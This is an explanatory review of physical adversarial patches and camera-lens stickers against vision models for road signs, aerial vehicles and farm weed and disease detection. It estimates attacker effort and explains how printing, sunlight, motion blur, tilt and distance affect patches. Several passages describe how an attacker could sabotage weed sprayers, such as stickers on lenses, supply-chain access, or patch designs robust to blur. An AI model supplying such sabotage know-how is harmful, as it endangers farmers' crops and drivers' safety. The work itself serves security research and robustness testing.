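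Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots to learn what spots a real sticker could produce, and limited the attack to those. The search varied only each dot's colour, with ten options, and its position, at first on a 45 by 45 grid. It tried all 20,250 combinations for one dot, kept the best, moved to the next dot, and repeated this until the result stopped improving. They then printed stickers with six dots and filmed 1,000 frames for each of five attacks on three objects. The classifier was correct in 194 to 330 frames per video and gave the attacker's label in 427 to 605.

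They report no matching videos without a sticker, and the classifier recognised only 64% of street signs in unaltered test photographs, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. Errors that match the attack's chosen label are better evidence that the sticker had an effect, because the classifier labelled street signs as "guitar pick" in about 0% of the unaltered photographs.

Zolfi and colleagues extended the method to a detector and tried to hide only stop signs. Their loss put most weight on hiding the signs but also penalised any change in the detector's confidence in other objects. They printed eight blurred ovals on transparent paper, put it on a webcam's lens and filmed a screen. The patch hid 42% of the stop signs and 22% of everything else, while random shapes hid 21% and 19%, so about half of the effect on stop signs came from having any coloured shapes on the lens. The test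 also lacked daylight and real depth.

Plain coloured film hid far more than the computed pattern. A red film hid 93% of the stop signs and a cyan film 99%, along with more than 80% of the other objects. Zolfi and colleagues treat the loss of other objects as a drawback and compare the effect to blocking the lens completely. But a sprayer that opens its nozzles only for weeds stops spraying if its detector finds nothing, so an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed doesn't need the computed pattern. The pattern would help only someone who wanted one species, such as nutgrass, to survive while the machine appeared to work normally.

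In most of the scenes with the computed patch, the detector found the stop sign, but very late. A sign presumably becomes easier to detect as the car approaches and the sign grows in the picture. A weed under a downward-facing camera stays about the same size as it crosses the frame, so a detector that misses it at first might never find it.

The patch also worked on models it wasn't computed for. Zolfi and colleagues measured average precision, a standard score that combines missed and false detections. In digital tests, a patch computed on YOLOv5 lowered the stop-sign score of another detector, Faster R-CNN, from 94% to 55%, and that of the older YOLOv2 from 82% to 57%. But all three models were trained on the same public image collection. A weed detector trained on a company's own photographs would have less in common with the attacker's model.

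The only commercial product tested was a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film on its front camera, the car displayed a red traffic light as green, and with a red film it failed to detect a stop sign. Both films were plain, with no computed pattern, and the paper gives no success rate.

In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues (2024) replaced the dots with a single translucent strip costing under $7. Their black-box attack needs only the detector's labels and confidence scores. It starts with a group of random strips, then repeatedly adjusts each one towards its own best result and the group's best result. In digital tests, a strip a tenth of the image wide and 30% opaque fooled the detector on 94% of the signs it had previously detected, after about 82 attempts per image.

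In outdoor tests with real signs filmed by a phone, the success rate is 83.31% in the paper's text but 88.31% in a table. The 27 combinations of distance and angle average about 84%, so the lower figure is probably right. It's uncertain how much the computation contributed, because colour made little difference, wide and fairly opaque strips reached 100% in the digital tests, and nobody tested a randomly placed strip in front of the phone. As written, the digital procedure also stops once it has fooled the detector on one image, whereas an attack on a sprayer would need a single strip that worked on thousands of different images.

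*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) argues that a sticker is easy to find once someone looks at the lens, and proposes a small scratch on the lens or its cover instead, which can pass for normal wear. Scratched covers are probably common on farm machines, so the scratch would be well disguised there. However, the attack is designed to disturb distance estimates and three-dimensional object detection, so the paper doesn't show that a scratch could hide weeds from an ordinary detector.

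### Ten thousand images per hectare

If each image covers 1 m², it takes 10,000 non-overlapping images to cover one hectare. Twenty patches on the ground, each in a different image, affect 0.2% of them. Overlapping the images increases their number but not the area that a patch covers.

Suppose the field has five weeds per square metre, or 50,000 per hectare. If every patch hid all the weeds in its image, the twenty patches would save 100 weeds. *Deep learning-based object detection model for location and recognition of weeds* (Akhtari, Navid and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model found 508 of 535 weeds in cereal fields, missing 5%. At that rate, the detector would miss about 2,500 weeds in this hectare without any attack. To double that number, an attacker would need 500 such patches, and laying one a minute would take more than eight hours. Choosing the weediest spots would help,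 but even at 50 weeds per square metre the twenty patches would save only 1,000.

A lens sticker affects much more of the field than a patch on the ground. A 13-row sprayer used in the AutoWeed trials had detection units between the rows, so a single lens covers roughly a thirteenth of the ground. In a 100-hectare field, that is nearly 8 hectares, or about 77,000 images of 1 m². If a sticker on that lens hid 42% of the weeds in view, the same share as the webcam sticker achieved with stop signs, it would hide about 3% of all the weeds in the field. Hiding as many with patches on the ground would take around 320 per hectare, even if each patch hid every weed in its image.

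A sticker on one lens would add fewer misses than the 5% the detector ordinarily makes, but it would leave a weedy strip at regular intervals across the field. The farmer would probably suspect a blocked nozzle or a dirty lens, and would find the sticker when wiping the lens.

### Who would still try

Reducing a whole farm's harvest with stickers on plants or soil would take hundreds of stickers per hectare, which should deter a vandal or competitor. Brown and colleagues warned that someone could share a universal patch online for others to print. Attackers would then need no skill, but they would still have to lay just as many copies.

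A few patches can affect a larger share of a small area. Only 80 images cover a demonstration strip 50 m long and 1.6 m wide, so eight patches could affect a tenth of it in front of potential buyers. The same applies to a trial plot where inspectors count the surviving weeds. A rival manufacturer therefore has more reason than a vandal to use patches.

The size of the field doesn't deter anyone who can reach the cameras, such as an employee, a repair technician or a supplier. Zolfi and colleagues mention the supply chain as one route to the lens. Patches fitted under the protective covers before delivery could affect every machine in a batch and would survive cleaning. But a supplier with that much access could simply alter the software, as could a hostile state.

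### Weeds that come to resemble the crop

Weeds can also evade a camera by evolving to look like the crop, which biologists call crop mimicry. Unlike a sticker, this change can spread on its own. In rice fields, people weeding by hand removed the barnyardgrass they could recognise, and the plants that looked more like rice survived to set seed. *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article on the weed-management site GROW, reports researcher Guy Coleman's concern that image-recognition algorithms could have the same effect. They might act faster than hand weeding, because farmers would use them over larger areas and more often.

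Coleman's team was then starting greenhouse experiments in which an algorithm classifies plants as wheat or annual ryegrass and the team breeds from the ryegrass the algorithm selects. *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that two generations of selection for wheat-like ryegrass produced inherited changes in shape, with a heritability of 0.43. Roughly, if the selected parents were 10 units more wheat-like than average, their offspring would be 4.3 units more wheat-like. Ryegrass can therefore change quickly under deliberate selection, but a sprayer in a working field may not select as strongly.

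Eugene Law, a weed ecologist quoted in the same GROW article, is less worried because sensors can also record infrared and other wavelengths that weeds and crops reflect differently. A ryegrass plant with wheat-like leaves might still look different in infrared. Coleman advises combining several methods of weed control, because if a farmer uses one algorithm for both spraying and tillage, the weeds it misidentifies survive both.

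## What printing, sunlight, motion and distance do to a patch

Poor colour reproduction, strong light and distance can each make a printed patch useless. Motion blur seriously weakens it only when the exposure is long or the patch is small. The same conditions also make the model less accurate even without a patch, so anyone testing a patch outdoors has to separate its effect from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

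### Ink and paper

A screen emits red, green and blue light, whereas ink only absorbs some of the light that falls on the paper. Printers therefore can't reproduce many of the vivid greens and blues an image file can store, and they substitute duller colours. The non-printability penalty discourages the use of such colours in a patch, but the ink, paper and camera still alter the colours that remain.

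In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a patch's effect survives printing. They computed patches to hide a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant from two object detectors. They pasted the patches into photographs, then printed the same patches on heavy paper with a professional printer costing about $35,000 and photographed the objects from half a metre away. The table gives each detector's average confidence in the correct object.

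| Detector and attack | No patch | Patch in the image file | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept about a fifth of their effect on YOLOv3 and about a quarter of their effect on Faster R-CNN. With average confidence around 0.9, a detector would still report most of these objects. Both detectors were general-purpose models for everyday objects, so this was not a test on a farm model, even though it included a potted plant.

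A careful attacker would probably lose less of a patch's effect. Biton and colleagues ran both attacks with the default settings of a public software library, and the original DPatch was a purely digital attack. The flowers that Doan and colleagues printed still worked in most video frames.

Biton and colleagues partly blame the printed colours, because 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. But that figure counts a pixel as different even if it is off by one brightness step out of 255, and 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest error in each printed patch averaged 221 steps, although a one-pixel misalignment at a black-and-white edge could produce an error that large even if the colours printed perfectly. The confidence scores are much better evidence that printing weakened the attack.

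Their solution is to compute the patch in place. A projector throws the pattern onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and software adjusts the pattern and repeats the process, so the calculation takes errors in colour and lighting into account. In their example with a cup, a printed patch left the detector's confidence at 1.0, while the projected one hid the cup completely. The method needs a stationary object and works best on a pale surface, and a projected pattern would hardly show up on a leaf in sunshine. An attacker could approximate the method by printing a patch, photographing it outdoors and correcting the colours over a few rounds.

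### Sun, shade and the camera's corrections

A camera sensor clips light above a maximum level, recording all of it as the same value. Two squares of a patch might have values of 0.9 and 0.5, where the maximum is 1.0. If the light doubles and the exposure stays the same, their values should rise to 1.8 and 1.0, but the sensor records both as 1.0. Both squares come out white, and the contrast between them disappears.

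Outdoors, parts of a patch can clip, meaning they reach the camera's maximum value and lose detail, even when the rest of the picture is well exposed. Green leaves reflect very roughly a tenth of visible light, and white paper reflects most of it. If the camera sets its exposure so that the leaves come out at 0.3 of the maximum, anything that reflects more than a third of the light will clip, including all the pale parts of a patch. A pattern pasted into an image file avoids this because its pixel values don't depend on the exposure. An attacker could print the patch darker, but that would reduce its contrast.

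Direct sun also casts hard shadows. Soil in full sun can receive around ten times as much light as soil in the shade of a leaf, a much larger difference than the 20% brightness changes in the cassava study. The shadow's edge may also cross the patch, and averaging over brighter and darker versions of the whole patch doesn't account for this uneven lighting.

Cameras then correct for the colour of the light through white balance, which multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that grey objects look grey. If foliage fills the picture, the software may treat the green of the leaves as green light and reduce the green values, which shifts the patch's colours towards magenta. Two phones may apply different factors to the same leaf.

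Glossy paper reflects the sun and sky, and from some angles the glare hides part of the pattern. Matt paper reduces the glare, but a sticker that has to survive rain probably needs a plastic coating, which tends to be shiny.

### A coloured lamp and its digital copy

In *Breaking the Illusion*, a 2024 EWSN conference paper, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested how well software can imitate changes like these. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room, and added a patch printed on ordinary paper. The patch was a quarter as wide as the picture and was designed to stop a YOLOv3 detector from finding the objects. They changed one condition at a time, first in the room and then in the image file, and measured the detector's mean average precision, which a successful patch lowers.

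The brightness test used a fixed camera exposure and light levels from 4 to 61 lux. The printed patch kept working as the room got darker, but once the light was strong enough to make the image clip, the detector scored as well as it did with no patch. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness, so a digital test would not have revealed this failure.

Even 61 lux is dim compared with full sunlight, which is around 100,000 lux. But clipping depends on how well the exposure suits the light, so images from a sprayer camera with a fixed exposure could also clip when the sun comes out. Images from a phone that sets its own exposure would clip less.

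Coloured light produced a larger gap between the physical and digital results. With the lamp at one setting, the detector scored 0.40 despite the patch, but it scored only 0.14 in the digital copy of that scene. The digital test therefore made the patch look much stronger than it was, even though the team had trained a small neural network to find the closest digital match. Across the whole colour wheel, the printed patch failed at lamp settings between about 200 and 300 degrees, roughly blue to magenta. The digital version showed only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees.

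The two versions differ because a lamp changes the light before it reaches the paper, whereas software changes the colours after the camera has recorded them. Suppose a patch has a red square with red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) next to a green square of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). A blue lamp that supplies only a tenth of the usual red and green light changes these values to (0.09, 0.01, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.09, 0.1). Both squares become almost black with a tinge of blue, and the difference in their red values shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08.

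Software that rotates the colours by a third of the colour wheel turns the red square green and the green square blue, but the contrast between them stays at 0.8. A patch that depends on that contrast would therefore still work after the rotation but fail under the lamp.

This simple model leaves out how paper scatters and absorbs light, which Schack and colleagues list among the likely causes. They suspect another cause is that the detector's training photographs include hardly any red or violet scenes.

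Reducing the number of colours in the image weakened the patch only slightly, so a printer's limited range of tones may matter less than the light on the print. However, the team tested colour reduction only digitally.

Light in a field is rarely blue or magenta, so the failure at those colours matters mainly for greenhouses with LED grow lights. More generally, a digital colour change can be a poor substitute for a real one. These results come from one indoor scene with no sun, wind or variation in paper, so they don't show how often a patch would fail outdoors.

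### From pixels to centimetres

A 16-pixel-wide patch spans a fourteenth of the width of a 224-pixel image. The sticker therefore has to be 1.4 cm wide in a leaf close-up that shows 20 cm, and 7 cm wide in a 1 m view under a sprayer boom. These sizes apply when the software shrinks the whole photograph to 224 pixels. If it crops out a piece, as in the cassava study, a smaller sticker fills the same number of pixels.

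A 1.4 cm sticker is easy to print, because 300 dots per inch gives about 170 dots across, or ten for each pixel of the pattern. Capturing those pixels with a camera is harder. The ground sampling distance, the width of ground or leaf that one image pixel covers, is 0.9 mm in the 20 cm view and 4.5 mm in the 1 m view. Detail finer than that blends into an average colour.

The size of a patch also affects how far away it can hide objects. In a digital test, Schack and colleagues moved their patch around the scene and found that it stopped hiding the tennis racket when the two were about 400 pixels apart. The camera's frames are 1,280 pixels wide, which would make the patch 320 pixels wide and its reach about 1.25 times its width. If the same ratio held in a field, a 7 cm patch on the soil would hide only weeds within about 9 cm of it. The ratio may well differ for small weeds, because the reach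 also depends on the object.

### Height and tilt

Doubling a camera's height doubles the ground sampling distance and halves the number of pixels across a sticker. If each pixel in a drone's image covers 1 mm of ground from a height of 5 m, a 3 cm sticker is 30 pixels wide. From 15 m, it is 10 pixels wide.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, tested the effect of drone height digitally, on photographs of vehicles. They computed a single pattern and pasted it onto every roof, at a width of 50 pixels in photographs from 50 m, 40 pixels from 70 m and 30 pixels from 90 m, which is roughly how a real sticker would shrink. They then repeated the test with smaller patches. The table gives the average precision of a YOLOv8 detector in per cent. A lower score means a stronger attack.

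| What was on the roof | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Random noise | 95.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| Computed patch, 50, 40 and 30 pixels | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Computed patch, 40, 30 and 20 pixels | 34.7 | 39.9 | 98.6 |
| Computed patch, 30, 20 and 10 pixels | 84.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the computed patch did more than just cover part of the roof. At 90 m, even the largest patch had lost most of its effect, and patches of 20 pixels or fewer had none. The effect also varied with height when pixel width stayed the same. A 30-pixel patch reduced the score to 84% at 50 m, 40% at 70 m and 75% at 90 m. A patch of fixed pixel width covers more of the vehicle from higher up, which might explain why it worked better at 70 m than at 50 m, but not why it worked less well at 90 m.

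To fool a crop drone, an attacker has to know its flying height or make the patch large enough to work from the greatest height the drone is likely to fly. The height of a sprayer's camera varies less, but the boom carrying it bounces. If the camera dips from 1 m to 0.8 m above the ground, the patch looks 25% wider.

Tilt narrows a patch in one direction. Its apparent width is its real width times the cosine of the angle, so a 16-pixel patch shrinks to 8 pixels at 60° and to 5.5 pixels at 70°. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated this with patches designed to make a classifier give one of 15 wrong labels. The success rate dropped steeply near 60° and was almost zero by 70°. For the five easiest labels, optimising the patches over tilts of up to 60° raised their average success rate across all tested tilts from 34% to 52%, but they still failed at about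 the same angle. The printed patch in the EWSN study worked only up to about 40° of tilt in either direction.

Turning a patch like a wheel doesn't narrow it, so an attacker can prepare for this more easily. When Lennon and colleagues optimised patches only in the upright position, the average success rate over a full turn was 8% for the easiest labels. Optimising over every rotation raised it to 81%. But for labels of medium difficulty, patches optimised this way stayed between 40% and 80%, whereas patches optimised only upright came close to 100% when kept upright. For the five hardest labels, the average never rose above 4%.

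Schack and colleagues' patch failed after turning by more than 20°, even though its makers had included rotation in the optimisation.

A patch seems likely to work better on soil than on a leaf, because a patch lying flat directly faces a downward-pointing camera. A sticker on an upright blade of grass could easily tilt by 70° or more, and patches tilted that far had almost no chance of working in the simulations.

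Lennon and colleagues also found that patches optimised over a wider range of distances worked over a wider range, and that within that range they worked better when they looked larger. On a bouncing boom, an upward swing would probably weaken the attack more than a downward one, because it would make the patch look smaller to the camera.

### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, a moving camera smears every point on the ground into a short streak:

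blur in pixels = speed × exposure time ÷ ground sampling distance

A sprayer driving at 20 km/h moves 5.6 mm per millisecond. If each pixel covers 1 mm of ground, a 1 ms exposure blurs the image by 5.6 pixels and a 0.1 ms exposure by 0.56 pixels.

The longer exposure blurs both ends of a 16-pixel patch into the surrounding soil, so only about the middle 10 pixels show the patch alone. Blur also averages neighbouring parts of the pattern. If light and dark stripes run across the direction of travel and shade smoothly into each other, the fraction of their contrast that remains is sin(πb/w) ÷ (πb/w), where b is the blur length and w is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe.

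| Width of a pair of stripes | Contrast left after 5.6 pixels of blur | Contrast left after 0.56 pixels of blur |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 7% | 88% |
| 4 pixels | 22%, with light and dark swapped | 97% |
| 8 pixels | 37% | 99% |
| 16 pixels | 81% | nearly 100% |

The 0.1 ms exposure leaves the patch almost intact. After the 1 ms exposure, only its broad light and dark areas remain, so a patch that relies on pixel-sized detail, like the ones for cassava leaves, would probably fail. The EWSN study supports this, since the detector did equally well with and without the patch once Schack and colleagues had digitally filtered out enough fine detail.

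An attacker can reduce the effect of blur in two ways. Stripes parallel to the direction of travel keep their contrast, so patches laid along a crop row could have a pattern that varies only across the row. A larger sticker also helps, because the ground moves 5.6 mm during a 1 ms exposure whatever the sticker's size. If the software shrinks a 1 m view to 224 pixels, a 16-pixel patch is 7 cm wide and smears by only 1.2 pixels.

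Motion blur varies a lot between real machines. The camera platform in *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* travelled at 4 km/h and moved less than half a millimetre during its exposure of 1/2500 of a second. In *Improved weed segmentation in UAV imagery of sorghum fields*, Genze, Wirth and colleagues (2023) flew a drone at 6.9 km/h with an exposure of 1/120 of a second and a ground sampling distance of 1 mm. The formula gives 16 pixels of blur for that flight, enough to smear a 16-pixel patch by its full width.

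Short exposures need strong light, because an exposure of 0.1 ms collects a tenth as much light as one of 1 ms. Cloud makes clipping less likely, but a machine without its own lamps then has to use a longer exposure, which makes blur more likely, or accept a noisier image.

### Rolling shutter

Many inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor one row at a time. If the scene moves during the readout, each row records it in a slightly different position. A shorter exposure removes motion blur but not this distortion, which depends on how long the camera takes to read all the rows.

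If a sensor takes 20 ms to read 1,000 rows, a machine travelling at 20 km/h moves 0.11 mm between rows. That is 0.11 pixels when each pixel covers 1 mm. If the rows run along the direction of travel, a 16-pixel patch leans sideways by nearly 2 pixels from top to bottom. If they run across it, the patch looks 14 or 18 pixels long, depending on the order in which the camera reads the rows.

An attacker can include these modest distortions in the random transformations used to compute the patch. Vibration is harder to predict, and a boom that shakes during the readout can make straight edges wavy. A global shutter avoids the problem by exposing every row at once.

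### Leaves, wind and dirt

Wind can blur a leaf in a photograph even if the phone is still. A leaf swaying at half a metre per second moves 5 mm during an exposure of 1/100 of a second. If the software shrinks a 20 cm view to 224 pixels, this is 5.6 pixels of blur, as much as the sprayer's 1 ms exposure produced. In bright sun, the phone might use an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, which would reduce the blur to about half a pixel. The user can also wait for the wind to drop.

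Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion* that wind blurs crop leaves by 5 to 15 pixels, and that a diseased spot is still detectable at 5 pixels but almost impossible to detect at 15. These values are only a rough guide, because they don't say how the values were measured, and a blur in pixels means little without the exposure time and the ground sampling distance.

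Curled leaves bend the pattern. A sticker wrapped around a quarter of a cylinder tilts by 45° at its edges, slightly more than the printed patch in the EWSN study could tolerate when the whole patch was tilted. When wrapped around half a cylinder, the sticker's edges face sideways and it looks about a third narrower than when flat. An attacker who has averaged only over flat patches hasn't prepared for either shape. A stiff sticker might hold a small leaf flat, but it could also make the leaf droop.

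Dew, dust or splashed soil can cover part of a patch, and dirt on the lens affects the whole image. *Computer Vision based Automated Quantification of Agricultural Sprayers Boom Displacement* (2025), a study of cameras that measure how far a spray boom moves, attributes difficult images mainly to blur and lens contamination, which was particularly common while the sprayer was moving. A dirty lens reduces the contrast of both the patch and the weeds.

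### What the same conditions do to the model

Genze and colleagues flew a drone over the same sorghum field in southern Germany twice, stopping for each photograph on the first flight and moving continuously on the second. They matched 1,300 pairs of sharp and blurred image pieces and trained a model to label each pixel as sorghum, weed or background. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones. If a model labels 100 pixels as weed, 100 pixels are actually weed, and 59 pixels are in both groups, its Dice score is 0.59.

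The model scored 0.91 on sharp pieces and 0.59 on blurred ones. It labelled some blurred sorghum as weed and some parts of weeds as sorghum, and missed small weeds altogether. A sprayer making these errors would spray crops and leave weeds alive, as an attacker would intend.

Adding blurred images to the training set didn't improve the score on blurred pieces. Sharpening the images first with a separate network raised the score on blurred pieces to 0.80, but lowered the score on sharp pieces to 0.87. Sharpening might also restore some of the detail in a blurred patch, which would help an attacker.

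Blur added by software does similar damage. In *WRA-Net*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2023) blurred photographs of carrots and weeds. The area shared by the model's labels and the correct ones, as a fraction of the total area they cover, fell from 0.67 to 0.38 for carrots and from 0.75 to 0.54 for weeds. Training on blurred images recovered only part of the loss.

Speed affects simpler systems too. Coleman, Macintyre and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating image-based fallow weed detection performance on Raphanus sativus and Avena sativa*, tested the OpenWeedLocator, an open-source weed detector, with four combinations of camera and software at up to 30 km/h. With one combination, the share of weeds detected fell from 74.8% at 5 km/h to 50.5% at 30 km/h. The device looks for green pixels instead of using a neural network, so an attacker could presumably trigger it with a piece of green card.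 Sprayers101's *How cameras, computers and cake recipes will drive the future* warns that this kind of detection can break down if the light changes substantially.

The effect of light on neural networks is less clear. *Deep Learning-based Weed Detection in Agricultural Images* (Genze, 2025) describes a model that labelled 86% of sorghum pixels correctly in photographs where the plants were older than those it was trained on but the light was similar. In photographs of younger plants in different light, it labelled only 50% correctly. Because the plants' age and the light changed together, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to light.

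The published figures for disease models don't show how much accuracy is lost to blur alone. Zhang and colleagues report that their modified detector was about 10% more accurate than the standard version on blurred images of wheat pest damage, but that difference measures the benefit of their modification. The pooled figure from Bappi and colleagues doesn't separate out blur either.

Poor conditions don't necessarily protect the model from a patch. In the example of the weed with a confidence of 0.72 and the sprayer with a threshold of 0.40, a patch in a sharp image has to lower the confidence by more than 0.32 to keep the nozzle shut. If blur alone lowers it to 0.50, the patch has to lower it by only a little more than 0.10. A weakened patch might still do that, so the outcome depends on whether blur harms the patch more than it harms the view of the weed. None of these studies measured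 both on plants.

### The random-pattern control

In an outdoor test, the random pattern that Thys and colleagues used as a control must be the same size as the patch and be tested under the same conditions. The made-up example below shows how many of 100 weeds the detector finds.

| Images | No sticker | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 95 | 90 | 30 |
| Blurred | 60 | 54 | 48 |

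In the blurred images, the detector misses 52 of the 100 weeds with a computed patch, 46 with a random patch and 40 with no patch. The 52% miss rate therefore greatly overstates the effect of the computed pattern, which accounts for only six misses, or 11% of the weeds found with the random patch. With only 100 weeds, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. In the sharp images, the computed pattern accounts for 60 misses, or 67% of the weeds found with the random patch.

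The random pattern should be printed on the same printer and paper as the patch, so that any glare affects both stickers equally. The tester should alternate between the stickers every few minutes, since the sun moves and clouds pass. Biton and colleagues found that images of an unchanged scene differ even in a laboratory, so the tester should photograph each set-up several times.

Pure noise isn't an ideal control in blurred or distant images because it fades to a uniform grey. A fairer control is the computed patch cut into squares and shuffled, which keeps its colours and some of its coarse contrast. On a diseased leaf, the patch and the control also have to go in exactly the same place, so that they cover the same lesions.

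## Attack success rates outside the lab

Nobody appears to have published a printed or field test of an adversarial patch against a plant disease or weed model. The closest outdoor evidence comes from tests involving cars photographed from above, road signs and camera drones. Some printed patches in those tests worked on every attempt, while others never worked, and the published rates depend heavily on what each team counted.

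### Cars seen from above

Drone footage of a car is somewhat like boom-camera footage of a weed, since both cameras look down on a small target. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out a white-box attack on a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on overhead photographs of cars. They computed the patches on photographs of the same two places where they later tested them, a street seen from 40 m up in a building and a car park seen from a drone at 60 m.

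The team printed two designs on coated paper, a 1189 by 841 mm sheet for a car's roof and a set of three strips, each 3.2 m long, to lay on the ground around the car. They tested three cars, in sun and in shade, and filmed 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without. The table shows how much of the detector's objectness score each pattern removed on average.

| Place and patch | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
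|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

When printed and tested on the street, the roof sheet lost almost none of its effectiveness, but the ground strips went from the strongest design to the weakest. The roof sheet moves with the car and stays aligned with it, whereas the strips depend on their exact position around the car. A patch on the soil beside a weed would also depend on its exact position, although it would not tilt as a patch on a leaf does.

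Du and colleagues didn't print a random pattern as a control. Two of the three printed results in the car park were score reductions of 25% and 49%, smaller than the 51% reduction from a random pattern in the image files, so the computed pattern may have contributed little there. A 25% reduction wouldn't hide a car whose score started well above the detector's threshold.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same trial. Its table of printed results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores and both frame totals match the 2021 paper, so there is still only one set of printed results.

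Woo and Lee's digital tests are new, and their results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56%. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20%, and a computed one lowered it to 6%. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during the computation doesn't improve a patch, because the patches computed without weather removed more objectness. For the ground strips, they removed 86%, compared with 79% for those computed with weather. But measured by average precision, the patches computed with weather were more effective in all three layouts. With the ground strips, they lowered the detector's score to 4.9%, compared with 7.5% for those computed without weather.

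Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches in the Californian desert and found no video frame in which a patch worked as intended. They fixed sheets 4 feet (1.2 m) square to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed 22 videos from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m) in bright sun. They then ran the footage through four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, testing each patch on the model it was computed for and on others.

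In digital tests of the same attack, the larger patch reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 on the most accurate of the four models. But average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch had filled the image with false detections without hiding the vehicle. On another model, the patch did hide vehicles, and recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01.

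The patches most likely failed in print because of their scale. One was 160 pixels wide and computed on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm, so it represented a pattern 48 m across. The printed sheet was about forty times smaller. The team computed only one patch with random changes of size, and in a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size stopped it working. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their patches at the right scale for each scene. The desert trial is therefore weak evidence about what a careful attack could do from 120 m, although it is good evidence that a careless one fails at that distance.

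### Road signs, from research models to products

Researchers have been using stickers to attack road sign detectors for longer than they have been attacking plant models. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, an attack that hides a stop sign from a detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which collected figures from the original papers, lists RP2's success rate as 63.5% on the model it was computed for and 18.9% on other models. The stickers were large and easy to see.

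*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving. The attack was black-box, and the paper describes it as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such results hold for other products. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, from best-selling brands in the United States, and drove them past printed stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. They started about 50 m away and drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They had no access to the cars' detection models, so they used two public detectors to compute three published attacks, including RP2. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

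Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The team drove each three times. The attack fooled the car on all three drives in two combinations and on none in the other 28. That is a success rate of 6.67% (6 of 90 drives), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three drives are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail on all three about one time in sixteen. But 84 failures in 90 drives make it very unlikely that these attacks work on most cars.

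The team suspects that the cars' memory is a major reason. In three of the four models, a car that detected a sign for one second remembered it for at least a minute, until it drove past the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach. Driving at 5 mph also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, because covering 50 m takes 22 seconds at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

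Memory doesn't explain which cars were fooled. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of a car that remembers stop signs, and the one car that forgot them was never fooled. Differences between the cars' detection models probably mattered more, but the manufacturers keep those models secret.

### Rendering a patch realistically

A digital test can better match outdoor conditions if the software draws the patch as a camera would see it. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a test collection that does this with 14,651 real road signs in street photographs. For each sign, the software works out the viewing angle and light, then distorts the patch and adjusts its brightness to match. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the prints with the software's versions. All the attack results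 are simulated.

They computed one patch for each type of sign, with full access to the detector. For comparison, they ran the kind of test many earlier papers used, which pastes the patch onto a clean drawing of the sign and puts it on a random background. The table shows the share of detected signs that the patch made the detector miss or mislabel, first on the drawings and then on the realistic images.

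| Sticker | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 by 10 inches | 73%, then 39% | 89%, then 39% | 57%, then 28% |
| One, 10 by 20 inches | 88%, then 56% | 91%, then 53% | 73%, then 38% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches | 100%, then 82% | 100%, then 86% | 96%, then 84% |

Realistic rendering roughly halved the small sticker's success rate. The drop was much smaller for the two large stickers, which together would cover more than a third of a 36-inch stop sign. Hingun and colleagues say the large stickers are about the size of those in the 2018 attack, which may explain that attack's high success rate.

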